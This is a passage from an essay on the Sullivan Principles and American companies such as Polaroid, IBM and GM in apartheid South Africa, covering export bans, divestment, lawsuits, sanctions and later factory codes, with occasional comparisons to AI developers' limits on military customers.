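A bad grade could still hurt a company, because universities, pension funds, cities and states used the grades to decide which shares to keep. Many multinationals also tied their South African managers' bonuses to the grades. Within about five years, Seidman writes, managers had worked out that the surest way to get a good grade was to spend money in black communities. They competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances, and gave less attention to desegregation and promotion.

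The published totals for this spending do not agree. Huber gives $78 million between 1977 and 1983, and $22.4 million for 1983 alone. Seidman gives more than $15 million from 1977 to June 1985. Huber's 1983 figure, which comes from the signatories' own support office, is larger than Seidman's total for eight years, so Seidman probably counts a narrower range of spending. By Huber's figures, signatories spent about $340 in 1983 for each of their roughly 66,000 South African employees. Neither the companies nor Arthur D. Little measured how the money affected the people who received it.

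### How many companies signed

| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| March 1977 | 12 |
| Later in 1977 | 78 reporting |
| October 1981 | 144, of about 350 American companies in the country |
| 1983 | 146, of which 30 left or lost their place on the list that year |
| June 1985 | 157 |
| June 1987 | More than 100, of nearly 200 companies still there |

Sources differ on the number of signatories. Seidman gives 112 for 1985, not 157, and the lower figure may leave out companies that had signed but did not report.

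Thirty signatories left in 1983, the year the organisers began dropping companies that did not pay the annual fee of between $1,000 and $7,000. Loctite, a maker of fasteners, called the fee "low-grade blackmail". Weedon said that most of the companies that withdrew had neither ownership nor employees in South Africa, but Huber checked the 1983 report and found that at least 14 of the 30 had ten or more employees. Some of the companies least willing to report therefore dropped out of the figures, so the signatories' average performance could improve afterwards without any company doing better.

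### Conditions inside the plants

The companies did best at desegregating their buildings. In 1981, 95 percent of those that reported said they had opened every facility to all races, and in 1983 all but one said so. Schmidt (1982) explains in *One Step--in the Wrong Direction*, an analysis of Arthur D. Little's 1981 report with interviews from South Africa, that this meant less than it seemed to, because the companies were reporting that everyone in a given work area could use the same locker room. African and white employees seldom did the same jobs, so they seldom worked in the same area.

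The job figures support Schmidt. In 1981, 97 percent of the signatories' managers were white and 1.5 percent were African. Of the 39,183 African employees, 34 were training to be managers and 153 to be supervisors. Between 1979 and 1981, the share of supervisory trainees who were African, Asian or "coloured" (apartheid's term for people of mixed ancestry) fell from 72 percent to 42 percent.

Seidman follows the signatories for longer and finds some progress. These three groups' share of supervisory jobs rose from 3 percent in 1977 to 16 percent in 1993, although they made up about 65 percent of the signatories' workforce in 1981. At that rate, they would have needed about forty more years to hold half of the supervisory jobs. Progress was slow partly because of recession, since companies that are not hiring have few posts to fill.

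Pay is harder to judge. Arthur D. Little reported that the wages of African, coloured and Asian workers rose seven percent more than white wages between July 1980 and June 1981. Schmidt replied that the gap in money was still growing. Both could be true, because white wages started much higher. White manufacturing workers in South Africa earned 4.3 times as much as African ones in 1979. If white pay rose 10 percent from 430 and African pay rose 17 percent from 100, they would reach 473 and 117, and the difference would grow from 330 to 356. Seidman found no evidence that signatories narrowed the gap in average wages over the whole period.

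Far more companies declared support for union rights than signed contracts with African unions. In 1981, 99 percent of reporting units declared full support for their employees' right to join a union. Schmidt found only two American companies, Ford and Kellogg, that had contracts with African unions in 1980. Recognising a union also did little for a company's grade. BorgWarner, a car-parts maker, agreed to negotiate in 1980, and the union there later more than doubled the monthly minimum wage, but Arthur D. Little put the company in its bottom category that year. Many companies with consistently top ratings never recognised a union that represented black workers.

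Bernasek and Porter (1997), in *Private Pressure for Social Change in South Africa*, examined growth in non-white employment, wages, and advancement into supervisory and management jobs at a sample of signatories. They judged the impact of the code "modest at best". They also concluded that private pressure had not been a powerful force for social change, but employment figures can't settle that larger claim, since they show little about how the pressure affected the government.

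The code also reached few people. In 1981 the signatories employed about 83,000 people of all races, in a national workforce of 9.4 million. They employed only 0.7 percent of the country's African, coloured and Asian workers. Signatories claimed that they set an example for South African employers, which would have extended the code's effect, but nobody checked the claim.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement would have happened without the code. Pat Horn, a union activist whom Webb interviewed, recalled that workers at American multinationals seemed to fare better than those at South African companies. However, a 1975 study of 282 firms that Webb cites, from two years before Sullivan released his code, found foreign-owned companies more supportive of unions than South African ones, so the companies that signed may already have been better employers. When asked about the Sullivan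 Principles, black unionists most often replied "The what?", and union activists whom Seidman cites saw no difference in the 1980s between signatories and other multinationals.

### Apartheid law

Supporters of the code could make one plausible claim that it had changed the law. In July 1977, four months after its launch, the South African government appointed the Wiehahn Commission to review labour law. The commission's first report, in May 1979, recommended that the state recognise unions with black members, and its proposals included ending job reservation and the legal requirement for separate facilities at work. The government adopted many of the commission's recommendations over the next two years. The committee that ran the code for the signatories visited South Africa in 1978 and reported that many of the changes the commission was considering had first emerged with the Principles.

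That committee was judging its own work, and there are other explanations. More than sixty thousand workers had gone on strike in Durban in 1973. In 1976 police shot at student protesters in the township of Soweto, which set off a national uprising. Manufacturers were short of skilled labour and wanted black workers to fill the gap. The timing also counts against the code on the most important reform, because Sullivan added union rights to it four months after the Wiehahn reforms had changed the law.

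The government did not treat the code as a threat. Prime Minister P. W. Botha and his foreign minister, Pik Botha, both accepted it. In 1979 Pik Botha campaigned for a seat in parliament on a promise to end "petty apartheid", the segregation of everyday facilities, while the government continued to force black people into the homelands. In a survey Sullivan commissioned that year, black workers listed family life and freedom of movement among their priorities, and companies could do little about either by changing conditions in their factories.

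In some ways the state gained more control over the companies than they gained over the state. Schmidt describes the National Key Points Act of 1980, which required companies that the government designated as strategically important to cooperate with the army during unrest. Managers who refused faced fines or prison, and they could not tell their American parent companies about the designation. An executive in Detroit could therefore read a good report from Arthur D. Little without knowing what the company's South African plant had agreed to do for the army. Similarly, an AI developer whose model runs on a classified network may not know what the military does with it.

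No evaluation isolates the effect of the lobbying that companies promised in December 1984. By mid-1987, the government had not given black South Africans the vote, and many of the signatories had left.

### Divestment and the charge of camouflage

Outside South Africa, the code had its clearest effect on the divestment campaign, which pressed universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business there. Harvard responded to student protests in 1977 with "selective investment", keeping shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform, and other universities followed. Sullivan's code was the only way available to tell which companies those were. Seidman argues that the threat of share sales caused the quick rise in signatures, and that companies would have shown no interest in the code without that threat.

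Critics argued that small reforms in a few workplaces gave companies cover to stay in South Africa, where they supplied a repressive state with taxes, technology and goods that mattered far more than the reforms. The trade union federation FOSATU called the Principles "camouflage for employers", and Schmidt's *Decoding Corporate Camouflage* (1980) made the case at book length. Desmond Tutu, then general secretary of the South African Council of Churches, told Schmidt that black South Africans did not want apartheid "to be made more comfortable". Nelson Mthombeni, the president of a textile workers' union, said that some companies used the code to keep unions out by telling workers that integrated canteens proved they were treated fairly.

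There is good evidence that companies used the Sullivan Principles to resist calls for divestment. When Multinational Monitor surveyed the 50 largest American industrial companies in 1985, most of those with business in South Africa were quick to mention that they had signed and received high ratings. The magazine reported that companies had used the Principles against divestment for years. Selective investment also gave universities a respectable reason to keep shares that protesters wanted them to sell.

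It is much harder to say how much longer the companies stayed as a result. Without the code, a university might have sold its shares, or kept them all and asked nothing of the companies. The 1.29 percent vote at GM in 1971 suggests few investors were ready to force a withdrawal in the early 1970s, so the cover probably mattered more in the 1980s, when many were.

By that time opponents of the companies were also using the grades. Huber complained that universities and pension funds cited failing grades as a reason to sell their shares. He also objected that Sullivan was asking Congress to make the code compulsory and to ban new investment. Schmidt thought the code protected the companies from divestment, while Huber feared it would lead them to leave South Africa.

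Defenders of the code replied that it trained a workforce. In 1983, signatories reported 50,000 participants in training for job advancement and 35,000 black recipients of scholarships or tuition refunds. Some of these people must have benefited, but the figures record only enrolment, and Seidman judged that the training had little effect on who held which jobs in the signatory plants.

Webb's stronger argument for the code is that workers used it against the companies. *Diplomacy at Work* (2025), a summary of Webb's doctoral dissertation, describes how Ford laid off more than three hundred workers in Port Elizabeth in June 1979. Thozamile Botha, an employee and community leader, led strikes that began that October, and Ford fired hundreds of strikers. Because Ford had signed the Principles, the strikers' allies abroad could hold it to a public promise. The main American car workers' union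 pressed Ford's head office in Detroit, the US consul-general intervened, and Ford agreed to take everyone back.

The strike is good evidence that a weak promise can be useful to people organised enough to enforce it, but the promise may not have been necessary. Alec Erwin, a union leader at the time, told Webb that unregistered unions often targeted multinationals because unions in Europe, the United States or Scandinavia could put pressure on the parent company. That tactic also worked against companies that had never signed the American code. Sullivan supported the strikers in a private letter to Henry Ford II, but not in public. The workers took most of the risk. The government placed Botha under a banning order, with house arrest and constant surveillance, and he fled the country in May 1980.

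The campaigners who rejected the code may have done the most to strengthen it. Seidman argues that companies accepted stricter versions because activists kept demanding full withdrawal, which made each new version look moderate. The same activists later won a much larger victory when the United States imposed sanctions. *Norms Reconstituting Interests* attributes the sanctions to activists and a strengthened global norm of racial equality, and argues that strategic and economic interests do not fully explain them.

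### Sullivan's deadline and his call to leave

In May 1985 Sullivan announced that he would call on American companies to leave if the government had not abolished apartheid within two years. He told Christianity Today (1985) that autumn that he thought this was enough time, provided that companies around the world took a stand. In the same interview he said, "The principles cannot solve the problems of South Africa", because the real problem was freedom rather than jobs or equal opportunity at work.

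Sullivan also prepared a penalty for the companies. In November 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball*, he said that managers of pension, school and other funds holding $50 billion had made commitments he could use as leverage. This made the deadline a credible threat to leave, which the code had lacked in its early years. The threat put pressure on the government, which refused him a visa, only through the companies.

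Three days after the deadline passed on May 31, 1987, Sullivan kept his word and called on nearly 200 American companies to leave South Africa within nine months. He also asked for a US trade embargo and urged President Reagan to break off diplomatic relations, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa* reported. Many companies had made great progress, he said, but "the main pillars of apartheid still remain" and black people still could not vote. He admitted that he had agonised over what would happen to black workers. He also saw that American companies could be replaced, and said that an embargo would work only if other countries joined it and that Congress should consider action against any country that took over the business.

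Few of the people he addressed agreed with him. A council of 104 chief executives said their companies would keep following the Principles without him, and the State Department said it was more important than ever for American companies to stay. In South Africa, Mangosuthu Buthelezi, who led the government of the KwaZulu homeland, called Sullivan's timing "all wrong". According to a 1987 article on South African History Online, Buthelezi thought Sullivan was giving up on what could still be done and choosing a course that might undo what had been achieved.

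Sullivan's conclusion after ten years that the code had not brought down apartheid is strong evidence, because he had more reason than anyone to defend it. He still called the code "a catalyst for change" and said that he was not backing away from it, so his decision does not contradict the evidence of modest gains in the plants. Those ten years also did not fully test lobbying, because the companies had not promised to lobby until two and a half years before his decision.

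It doesn't show that leaving would work better, either. Sullivan was forecasting the effects of withdrawal, and in 1985 he had committed himself to a date without knowing what 1987 would look like, so Buthelezi's complaint about timing has some force. But a company that reconsiders each year whether to stay can always find some recent improvement to justify another year, a problem much like the one Hirschman described. Fixing a date in advance avoids this, though it means ignoring whatever changes in the meantime.

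Sullivan's call for companies to leave South Africa came too late to show how much power he had over them, because more than 100 had sold their South African subsidiaries in the previous 18 months, for reasons that included a failing economy and growing pressure at home. The companies that stayed kept the code going without Sullivan until 1994, but Oliver Williams, who sat on its board in those years, wrote that it lost funding, independence and public attention.

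## Selling to the apartheid state, and what happened when firms left

Some American companies in South Africa sold to the government, and Sullivan's code did not address these sales. Their position was much like that of a company that sells AI to a military. Polaroid, IBM and GM each said at some point that they would refuse some sales to the state, and all three eventually left the country.

### Polaroid and the passbooks

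Black South Africans had to carry passbooks containing their photographs. Polaroid, the Massachusetts instant-camera company, sold its products in South Africa through an independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch.

In 1970 two black employees at Polaroid's headquarters, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, noticed an identity card on a bulletin board. It had a colleague's picture, but the name was African and the card referred to South Africa. According to Jones, a scholar of Black photography, they then learned that the South African government was using Polaroid's technology to produce passbooks. They began handing out leaflets on October 5. As the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, they demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa, state its position on apartheid publicly and give its South African profits to the liberation movements. On October 27 they called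 for a worldwide boycott.

In a memo of October 6, quoted by Contreas (1971) in *Actions at Polaroid*, Polaroid denied that there was any sign the government was using its ID-2 identification system for apartheid, but said its distributor had resold the system to the South African Army and Air Force to identify their personnel. On October 21 the company announced that it would stop selling any product, including film, that might be used for passbooks, whether "directly or indirectly". Contreas, who supported the workers, took this as an admission. But *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy* (1970) reported that the distributor was selling other Polaroid equipment to the government, so the company may only have been unable to rule out that use.

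Polaroid next sent two black and two white employees to South Africa, but nobody from the workers' movement. Edwin Land, who ran the company, was aware of the attention and said, "If Polaroid can't make the grade, none of us can," according to *The US Responds to Apartheid* (Brown, 2013). In January 1971 the company announced in full-page newspaper advertisements, headed "An Experiment in South Africa", that it would stay and keep trading with private customers, but that its distributor would stop selling to the government. Polaroid also promised much better pay for the distributor's non-white employees, training for important jobs, and a share of its South African profits for black education.

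Polaroid had now tightened its limit twice. At first it refused to sell its identification system to the government for the passbook programme. In October 1970 it extended the refusal to any product that might serve that purpose, and in January 1971 to all government sales. The January 1971 rule was by far the easiest to enforce, because a dealer knows who is buying film but not what the buyer will photograph. Most use restrictions that AI companies write resemble the October 1970 rule, since they depend on what the customer does with the product.

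Polaroid fired Hunter on February 10, 1971, a week after she and her fellow organiser Williams testified against the company at the United Nations. Brown writes that Williams had already resigned in protest, but the African Activist Archive's *Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement* states that Polaroid fired him too.

### How the ban on government sales failed

Indrus Naidoo, a South African who had served ten years in prison for sabotage against the apartheid state, worked for the distributor Frank & Hirsch. In 1975 he discovered that the company was still supplying the government, including the military. To hide the sales, it left goods in unmarked boxes at a local drugstore, where government vans collected them.

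Naidoo copied an invoice and gave it to a visitor from an American campaign group, which kept it secret for two years because publishing it would have put Naidoo in danger. After Frank & Hirsch dismissed him and he went into exile in 1977, the American Committee on Africa passed the invoice to the Boston Globe. Polaroid investigated, concluded that its distributor had lied, and cut off all business with South Africa on November 21, 1977. According to *Robert Lenzner uncovers the Polaroid scandal in South Africa*, a page in the archive of the Boston broadcaster GBH, Polaroid was the first major American firm to leave for political reasons. Polaroid's managers denied knowing about the sales.

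The ban had been in place for nearly seven years, and the distributor, Frank & Hirsch, had broken it for at least two of them. Polaroid could have caught the sales earlier by auditing the distributor's invoices, and it had reason to be suspicious. In 1970 a Polaroid official had praised Frank & Hirsch for giving black workers full equality. Frank & Hirsch told a Johannesburg newspaper that full equality was impossible, adding, "We are governed by the laws of the country."

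Those laws gave the distributor a motive to cheat besides money. Brown suggests that Frank & Hirsch may have lied because refusing to sell to the government was illegal. Polaroid thus relied on a company that could get into trouble at home for keeping Polaroid's promise. An AI developer that sells through a contractor similarly relies on a company with its own reasons to please the customer.

The public learned of the breach only because an employee took a serious personal risk. Nothing in Polaroid's record before 1977 suggests that its managers would have found it themselves. They acted quickly once they learned of it, so their promise to stop selling to the government was probably sincere.

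Polaroid's exit had little effect on the passbook system, which lasted until 1986, because the company's film was easy to replace. Eastman Kodak, the world's largest maker of film and cameras, still had a South African business nine years later, and the government would have had other sources even if Kodak had refused to sell to it.

Polaroid may have had more influence on other companies. *The World Is Watching* (2006), a business history study, concludes that Polaroid's attempt at engagement "proved futile" but led other American firms to question their presence in South Africa. It also credits the experiment with inspiring student divestment campaigns and Leon Sullivan's code. The influence on Sullivan is plausible, since his code asked for much the same improvements in pay and training. If so, Polaroid's example also encouraged other companies to stay. Sullivan launched his code eight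 months before Polaroid gave up.

### The arms embargo and the American export ban

Governments could set limits with more force than a company could. In 1963, the UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo on South Africa. On November 4, 1977, less than three weeks before Polaroid left, Resolution 418 made the embargo mandatory. States had to stop supplying "arms and related matériel of all types", including military vehicles and paramilitary police equipment. The United States, Britain and France agreed to the embargo after vetoing wider economic sanctions.

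Governments disagreed about what counted as related matériel. The Carter administration included computers. Britain treated them as ordinary trade even when the police or the army bought them, according to *History and the Technopolitics of Identity*, a history of apartheid's computers and nuclear programme. The wording was deliberately vague, and American diplomats were told not to interpret it.

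In February 1978 the US Department of Commerce went well beyond the UN embargo. It banned exports of any goods, military or not, that the exporter "knows or has reason to know" would go to the South African military or police. The ban also covered goods these forces would use to service their equipment.

Some evidence suggests that American export controls worked when officials enforced them. *United States Restrictions on Exports to South Africa* (1979) puts average American aircraft sales to South Africa at over $170 million a year from 1974 to 1976, when the government allowed the sale of many aircraft with both civilian and military uses. The Carter administration began to apply the existing rules more strictly in 1977, and sales in the first half of that year were $13 million, an annual rate of about 15 percent of the earlier average. A few large orders can change half-year sales a lot,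 but the fall is too big to dismiss.

Officials had little control over goods once they reached South Africa. A 1970 law let the South African government seize any goods it considered necessary for security, so a computer an American firm sold to a civilian buyer could legally end up with the army. Enforcing an American restriction on use might even have broken South African law. The US Department of Commerce could punish a buyer by refusing it future exports, but it does not seem to have done so regularly.

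Companies also had ways around the ban. The researcher Thomas Conrad (1982), in *U.S. Data Processing Corporations Are Supplying South Africa with the Brains*, lists several:

- American firms could supply parts made outside the United States. A South African industry analyst estimated that their foreign subsidiaries made over 70 percent of the American computer equipment sold in the country.
- A foreign company could build American parts into its own product. In 1978 the British computer maker ICL sent the South African police a system that contained nine storage units from the American firm Control Data, which denied responsibility.
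- South Africa's central purchasing board ordered equipment for many departments and could hide which one would use it.

Conrad worked for a Quaker peace organisation that campaigned for tighter controls, but a US embassy cable supports his point about foreign parts. An official wrote in August 1979 that most American firms had kept up their sales by turning to suppliers outside the United States.

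The Reagan administration loosened the ban on March 1, 1982, after companies lobbied for the change. The police and military could now buy many non-military goods if these would not "contribute significantly" to their work. Foreign-made systems could include up to 20 percent American parts. An export official admitted that the government had no criteria for what was significant. In a speech to the House of Representatives, *Disapproval of New Trade Policy with South Africa*, Crockett (1982) called this the end of a four-year-old policy. The conservative Heritage Foundation had complained in *U.S. Exports to South Africa* that Carter's rules gave officials "carte blanche" to block any export. The administration argued that the controls hurt American business without weakening apartheid.

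In 1983 the US government replaced the general rule on computers with a list of five "apartheid-enforcing agencies" that could not buy them. Any other agency could buy a computer and pass it on. The Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which Congress passed over President Reagan's veto in October 1986, tightened the rules again. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reported that American officials later visited buyers to check that computers had not moved to banned agencies, and that customs officers had opened 14 cases of illegal exports, one of which had led to a conviction.

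### IBM and the population registers

IBM controlled nearly half of South Africa's computer market in the 1970s. Its most controversial customer was the Interior Department, which used two IBM computers for a register of seven million people whom the government classified as white, Asian or "coloured". IBM had also bid for the register of the black population, which supported the passbook system, but lost to ICL. IBM officials defended the Interior Department's register by pointing out that it left out black people. Conrad replied that apartheid depended on classifying everyone by race.

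The lost bid is unusually clear evidence that the government could have replaced one supplier with another, because two capable firms competed for the work and either would have built the system. In a pamphlet kept by the Anti-Apartheid Movement Archives, British campaigners counted 31 ICL machines in South African municipalities, city corporations and provincial administrations alone. If IBM had refused on its own, the state would probably have bought from ICL or another foreign firm.

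A joint refusal would have hurt South Africa far more, because the country had almost no computer industry of its own. Its officials and businessmen said openly that it would stop functioning without computers. Britain's narrow reading of Resolution 418 made a joint refusal impossible, but about 2,000 ICL workers in Britain tried to enforce a limit by going on strike in 1978 over sales to the South African police.

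IBM promised that it would not knowingly sell equipment to customers who would use it for repression. The word "knowingly" weakened this promise considerably, since the company seldom had to find out how customers would use the equipment. Before the 1978 ban, the South African military was already using IBM equipment in a command system that helped plan battles and move troops. After the ban, IBM stopped selling directly to the military, but local companies maintained many of the military's machines.

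Sources disagree about how much the computers helped the police. Conrad's organisation published a booklet in which an operator types in a street name and at once gets the names, pass numbers and fingerprints of every black resident. The historian Paul Edwards later interviewed about two dozen people who had worked in the South African government and computer industry. Their accounts, reported in *History and the Technopolitics of Identity*, suggest such a search was impossible. The fingerprints were still on paper, and the police got most of their information from informers, detention and torture. The activists also claimed that IBM had supplied the police with law enforcement software, but this is unlikely because the police used ICL machines that could not easily run it.

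The interviewees had reason to play down their part, and the police destroyed most of their records around 1992, so nobody can now settle the matter. The history argues that the registers mattered in another way, by making white minority rule look like modern European administration and therefore more legitimate.

There is also evidence that influence ran from the customer to the supplier. In October 1978 the US embassy summarised a secret South African study of the threat of sanctions. According to the study, multinational companies were preparing to get around any sanctions through affiliates in other countries, and were valuable partly because they had "a restraining effect on policymakers abroad". South Africa's government thus expected its suppliers to lobby their own governments on its behalf, and the companies did lobby for the looser rules of 1982.

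IBM ignored rules on segregated toilets in its own offices, trained black systems engineers from the late 1970s and promoted some black staff to executive posts. Several leaders of South Africa's computer industry started there. But nothing suggests that these changes altered what the government did with IBM's machines.

In October 1986 IBM announced that it would sell its South African subsidiary to local employees. Jack Clarke, who ran the subsidiary, recalled that senior managers could no longer justify the time they spent defending it to Congress and the public. The subsidiary was small enough to give up easily. IBM reported that it had 1,914 employees at the end of 1984 and brought in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue.

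### General Motors and the police trucks

GM built vehicles in Port Elizabeth and sold them to the security forces. BusinessLIVE's *General Motors Exit* (2017), an opinion column, describes how the police, the army and the security branch patrolled black townships in GM's Bedford trucks. These trucks made up 10 percent of the vehicles GM supplied to the government by 1986. The column also accuses GM of telling the security branch about union leaders in its plants. An internal GM memo from May 1977, cited in the 1979 article on export rules, concerns plans to coordinate plant security with South African forces during unrest. The memo is evidence that GM cooperated with those forces, but not that it informed on workers.

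The 1978 ban did not stop the truck sales, presumably because GM assembled the vehicles in South Africa and could get parts from outside the United States. GM ended its sales to the police and military only in May 1986, to comply fully with sanctions the Reagan administration had imposed the previous autumn. It kept selling to other branches of the government, the Los Angeles Times reported in *GM Halts Sales to South Africa Police, Military* (1986). Fifteen years earlier, Polaroid had promised to stop all sales to the government.

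Five months later GM announced that it would leave altogether. Its chairman, Roger Smith, blamed the slow pace of change in apartheid, according to NZPA-Reuter's *G.M. abandons S.A. plant*. The subsidiary was also losing money. An industry analyst told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that GM wanted to avoid resistance from American consumers and investors, and that poor sales had made the decision easier.

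GM transferred the plant to its local managers, who renamed the company Delta. According to Against the Current (1987), a socialist magazine, workers who feared for their jobs went on strike for severance pay, and the company dismissed 450 of them and hired replacements. GM's withdrawal thus hurt some of the people it was supposed to help, though mostly because of how the managers handled it.

### Whether the successors kept supplying the state

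The sales to local owners changed who profited from the businesses more than they changed what the government could buy. GM's plant kept running, and Delta kept its licensing links with GM. IBM's former subsidiary had the same staff and customers. Time reported that Kodak went further than GM or IBM in November 1986, selling its South African business and refusing to sell any products to customers there.

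Delta and IBM's successor almost certainly went on supplying civilian departments. GM had sold to them until it left, the government was the country's largest user of computers, and the new owners had no reason to stop.

The evidence about the police and army is weaker. GM's management had banned those sales, and Delta's owners were free to reverse the ban. American export rules still applied to parts from the United States, but officials had to find out where the parts went. South Africans who later sued IBM claimed that its American headquarters stayed closely involved in the business after the sale and kept providing restricted goods, according to VICE News' *South African plaintiffs are using an 18th century law*. No court tried that claim.

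GM lost its ability to set limits when it sold the plant. If it had stayed, it could have kept its ban on sales to the police in force. This is the best argument for engagement that the South African record offers, but GM had owned the factory for decades before it used that power. Pressure for withdrawal and sanctions led it to impose the ban.

GM returned three years after the first democratic election. Just Auto reported that it bought 49 percent of Delta in 1997.

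### How the Truth Commission and the courts judged suppliers

South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission investigated human rights abuses under apartheid and published its main findings in October 1998. After hearings on business in November 1997, it distinguished three degrees of involvement:

| Degree | What the business did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Helped to design and carry out apartheid policies | Mining companies that shaped the migrant labour system |
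| Second-order | Supplied products or services knowing that the state would use them for repression | A company that sold armoured vehicles to the police in the mid-1980s |
| Third-order | Profited from ordinary business in an economy organised by race | Most other businesses |

The Commission excluded from second-order involvement any sales that nobody could reasonably have expected to contribute to repression, such as houses built for state employees. It did not assess foreign suppliers one by one. By its test, GM's trucks for township patrols look like second-order involvement, because the police used them openly. IBM's register is harder to place because the company knew that the database classified people by race, but its link to any particular act of repression was less direct.

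In 2002 victims of apartheid sued more than twenty foreign banks and companies under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US courts over violations of international law. allAfrica's *South Africa* reported that the Khulumani Support Group, which brought one of the suits, cited IBM's rental of a computer for the population register.

In April 2009 Judge Shira Scheindlin in New York dismissed the claims against the banks, but let parts of the case continue against Ford, GM, IBM and two German companies. She distinguished general-purpose goods from tailored ones. Selling the police ordinary cars and trucks was not enough to make a company liable, but selling vehicles with military features, or supplying computer systems made for registering people by race, could be. Lepora and Goodin draw the line between contributors and co-principals in much the same place.

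The claimants never got to trial. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled in another case, *Kiobel v. Royal Dutch Petroleum*, that such claims must have a strong connection to the United States. The federal appeals court in New York then rejected the remaining claims against Ford and IBM in July 2015. The claimants had mainly alleged that Ford controlled its South African subsidiary, which the court held was not enough. They had plausibly alleged that IBM's American staff designed technology for identity documents that stripped black people of their South African citizenship. But they also had to show that IBM acted for that purpose, and the court held that knowing the result was not enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 2016.

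Only GM, by then in bankruptcy, paid anything. Ephraim (2012), in *US General Motors settles apartheid reparations claim*, reports that an American court approved its settlement with 25 South Africans harmed by the security police.

The Commission thus treated a supplier's knowledge as enough for serious blame, while the appeals court required the supplier to share the customer's wrongful purpose. Few suppliers do, so the court's standard would leave most of them legally safe whatever they knew. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gave them little reason to enforce limits.

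### What divestment, bank lending and sanctions did

Campaigners hoped that selling shares would punish companies that stayed in South Africa. In a 1999 paper, *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan tested this by looking at how share prices moved when legislators or shareholders put pressure on companies and when companies announced they were leaving. They found little discernible effect on the value of the companies or on South African financial markets, and concluded that investors had treated the boycott as a "sideshow".

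This result makes sense, because when a university sells its shares, the company loses no money, and other investors will buy the shares as long as the profits look the same. But price movements around an announcement miss effects that investors had already expected, and they don't measure the demands on managers' time, which Clarke said drove IBM out.

Bank lending was different. In July 1985, shortly after the government declared a state of emergency in response to a widespread uprising, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. By the start of September the government had suspended repayments on about $14 billion of the country's roughly $24 billion of foreign debt.

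When a bank stops lending, it leaves no factory behind for managers to keep running. A supplier in a boycott gains by selling when its rivals refuse, but when one bank calls in its loans, the others have more reason to do the same, because the last to leave may not get its money back. The banks therefore acted together without needing to agree, mostly to protect their own money.

Trade sanctions came later and were partial. The American act of October 1986 banned new investment and loans, as well as imports of South African coal, steel, uranium, textiles and farm products. South African exporters found other buyers for many of these goods, often at lower prices. In *Sanctions on South Africa: What Did They Do?* (1999), Philip Levy, an economist then at Yale, argued that the economic effect of sanctions had been too small to explain the end of apartheid. He gave more weight to opposition inside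 the country, the economic inefficiency of apartheid, and the collapse of Soviet communism, which made the government less afraid of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement.

*How Sanctions Work* (1999), a collection edited by the political scientists Neta Crawford and Audie Klotz, describes more ways sanctions can work. They can hurt a government until it drops a policy, or deny it particular resources. They can also show the policy's supporters that the rest of the world rejects it, or divide the groups that keep the government in power. A measure can fail in one of these ways and succeed in another. The arms embargo, for example, pushed South Africa to build a large weapons industry, but that industry could not make everything, and by the late 1980s the country's air force was flying ageing fighters against newer Soviet-built aircraft over Angola.

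Levy's argument is strongest against the claim that lost trade forced the government to give in. It is weaker against the idea that sanctions and isolation persuaded white voters and business leaders that apartheid had no future, which trade figures cannot measure. The order of events does not separate the causes either:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1984 | An uprising begins in the townships south of Johannesburg |
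| July to September 1985 | State of emergency; banks stop renewing loans; Reagan orders limited sanctions |
| May 1986 | GM ends sales to the police and military |
| October 1986 | GM and IBM announce that they will leave; Congress passes wider sanctions |
| November 1989 | The Berlin Wall falls |
| February 1990 | The government lifts its ban on the ANC and frees Nelson Mandela |
| April 1994 | First election open to all races |

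The uprising came first. It frightened the banks, put South Africa on American television and gave the divestment campaign its large following, so corporate exit was partly an effect of internal resistance. Counting the two as independent causes would give exit too much credit. But foreign pressure also encouraged people inside the country, and it may deserve some credit for later resistance. Because this happened once, in one country, no statistical method can divide the credit precisely.

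The departures of Polaroid, GM and IBM probably did little harm to the state, because other suppliers or the firms' own successors could meet its needs. Losing foreign loans did more damage, which the government could not easily repair. The companies' departures may still have mattered as a signal, and some of the people with most at stake thought so. Steve Biko, a leader of the Black Consciousness movement, said in 1976 that the United States should discourage investment and that black South Africans were willing to suffer the consequences. After apartheid ended, Desmond Tutu said that South Africans could not have won their freedom without boycotts and divestment abroad. Tutu had campaigned for those measures for years and was not neutral, but he was better placed than an economist to know whether they had kept people's hopes up.

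## Codes of conduct for factories and private security contractors

In the 1980s, clothing and shoe brands moved much of their production to Asian factories they did not own. Reporters and campaigners later found child labour and dangerous conditions in some of them, and the brands responded much as Leon Sullivan had for American companies in South Africa, with codes of conduct and inspections. A 2003 World Bank study estimated that more than 1,000 corporate codes existed. The private security industry wrote its own code after American guards killed civilians in Baghdad in 2007.

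There is better evidence about some of these codes than about the Sullivan ratings, because researchers could compare factories or companies before and after a code reached them. The codes were also easier to enforce than an AI company's restrictions on a military. A brand can inspect its supplier's factory and move its orders if it is dissatisfied, and a security contractor that signs a code is restricting its own guards. An AI company has to police a customer that can switch to another supplier.

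### Nike's inspections

Nike wrote a code for its suppliers in 1992, but its reputation got worse for several more years. In 1998 its co-founder Phil Knight said its product had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse." By the mid-2000s Nike had 90 compliance staff in 21 countries, who monitored more than 800 factories with over 600,000 workers.

Nike gave its inspection records to researchers at MIT. Locke, Qin and Brause (2006) analysed two of the company's measures in *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* In announced management audits, Nike's own staff spent about 48 hours at a factory and scored it out of 100 on more than 80 items. Local compliance managers also graded factories from A to D, based on everything Nike knew about them. The records date from 1998–2005, according to the version that Locke and colleagues published in 2007.

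The two measures gave different results. The 117 factories that Nike audited twice raised their average audit score from 64 to 70. But among the 763 factories that received more than one grade, 42 percent kept the same grade, 36 percent got a worse one and 22 percent got a better one. Nike's staff suggested in interviews that this was because the audit relied heavily on documents, and factories were learning to prepare their paperwork and perhaps to coach their workers, while local managers graded what they saw on the factory floor.

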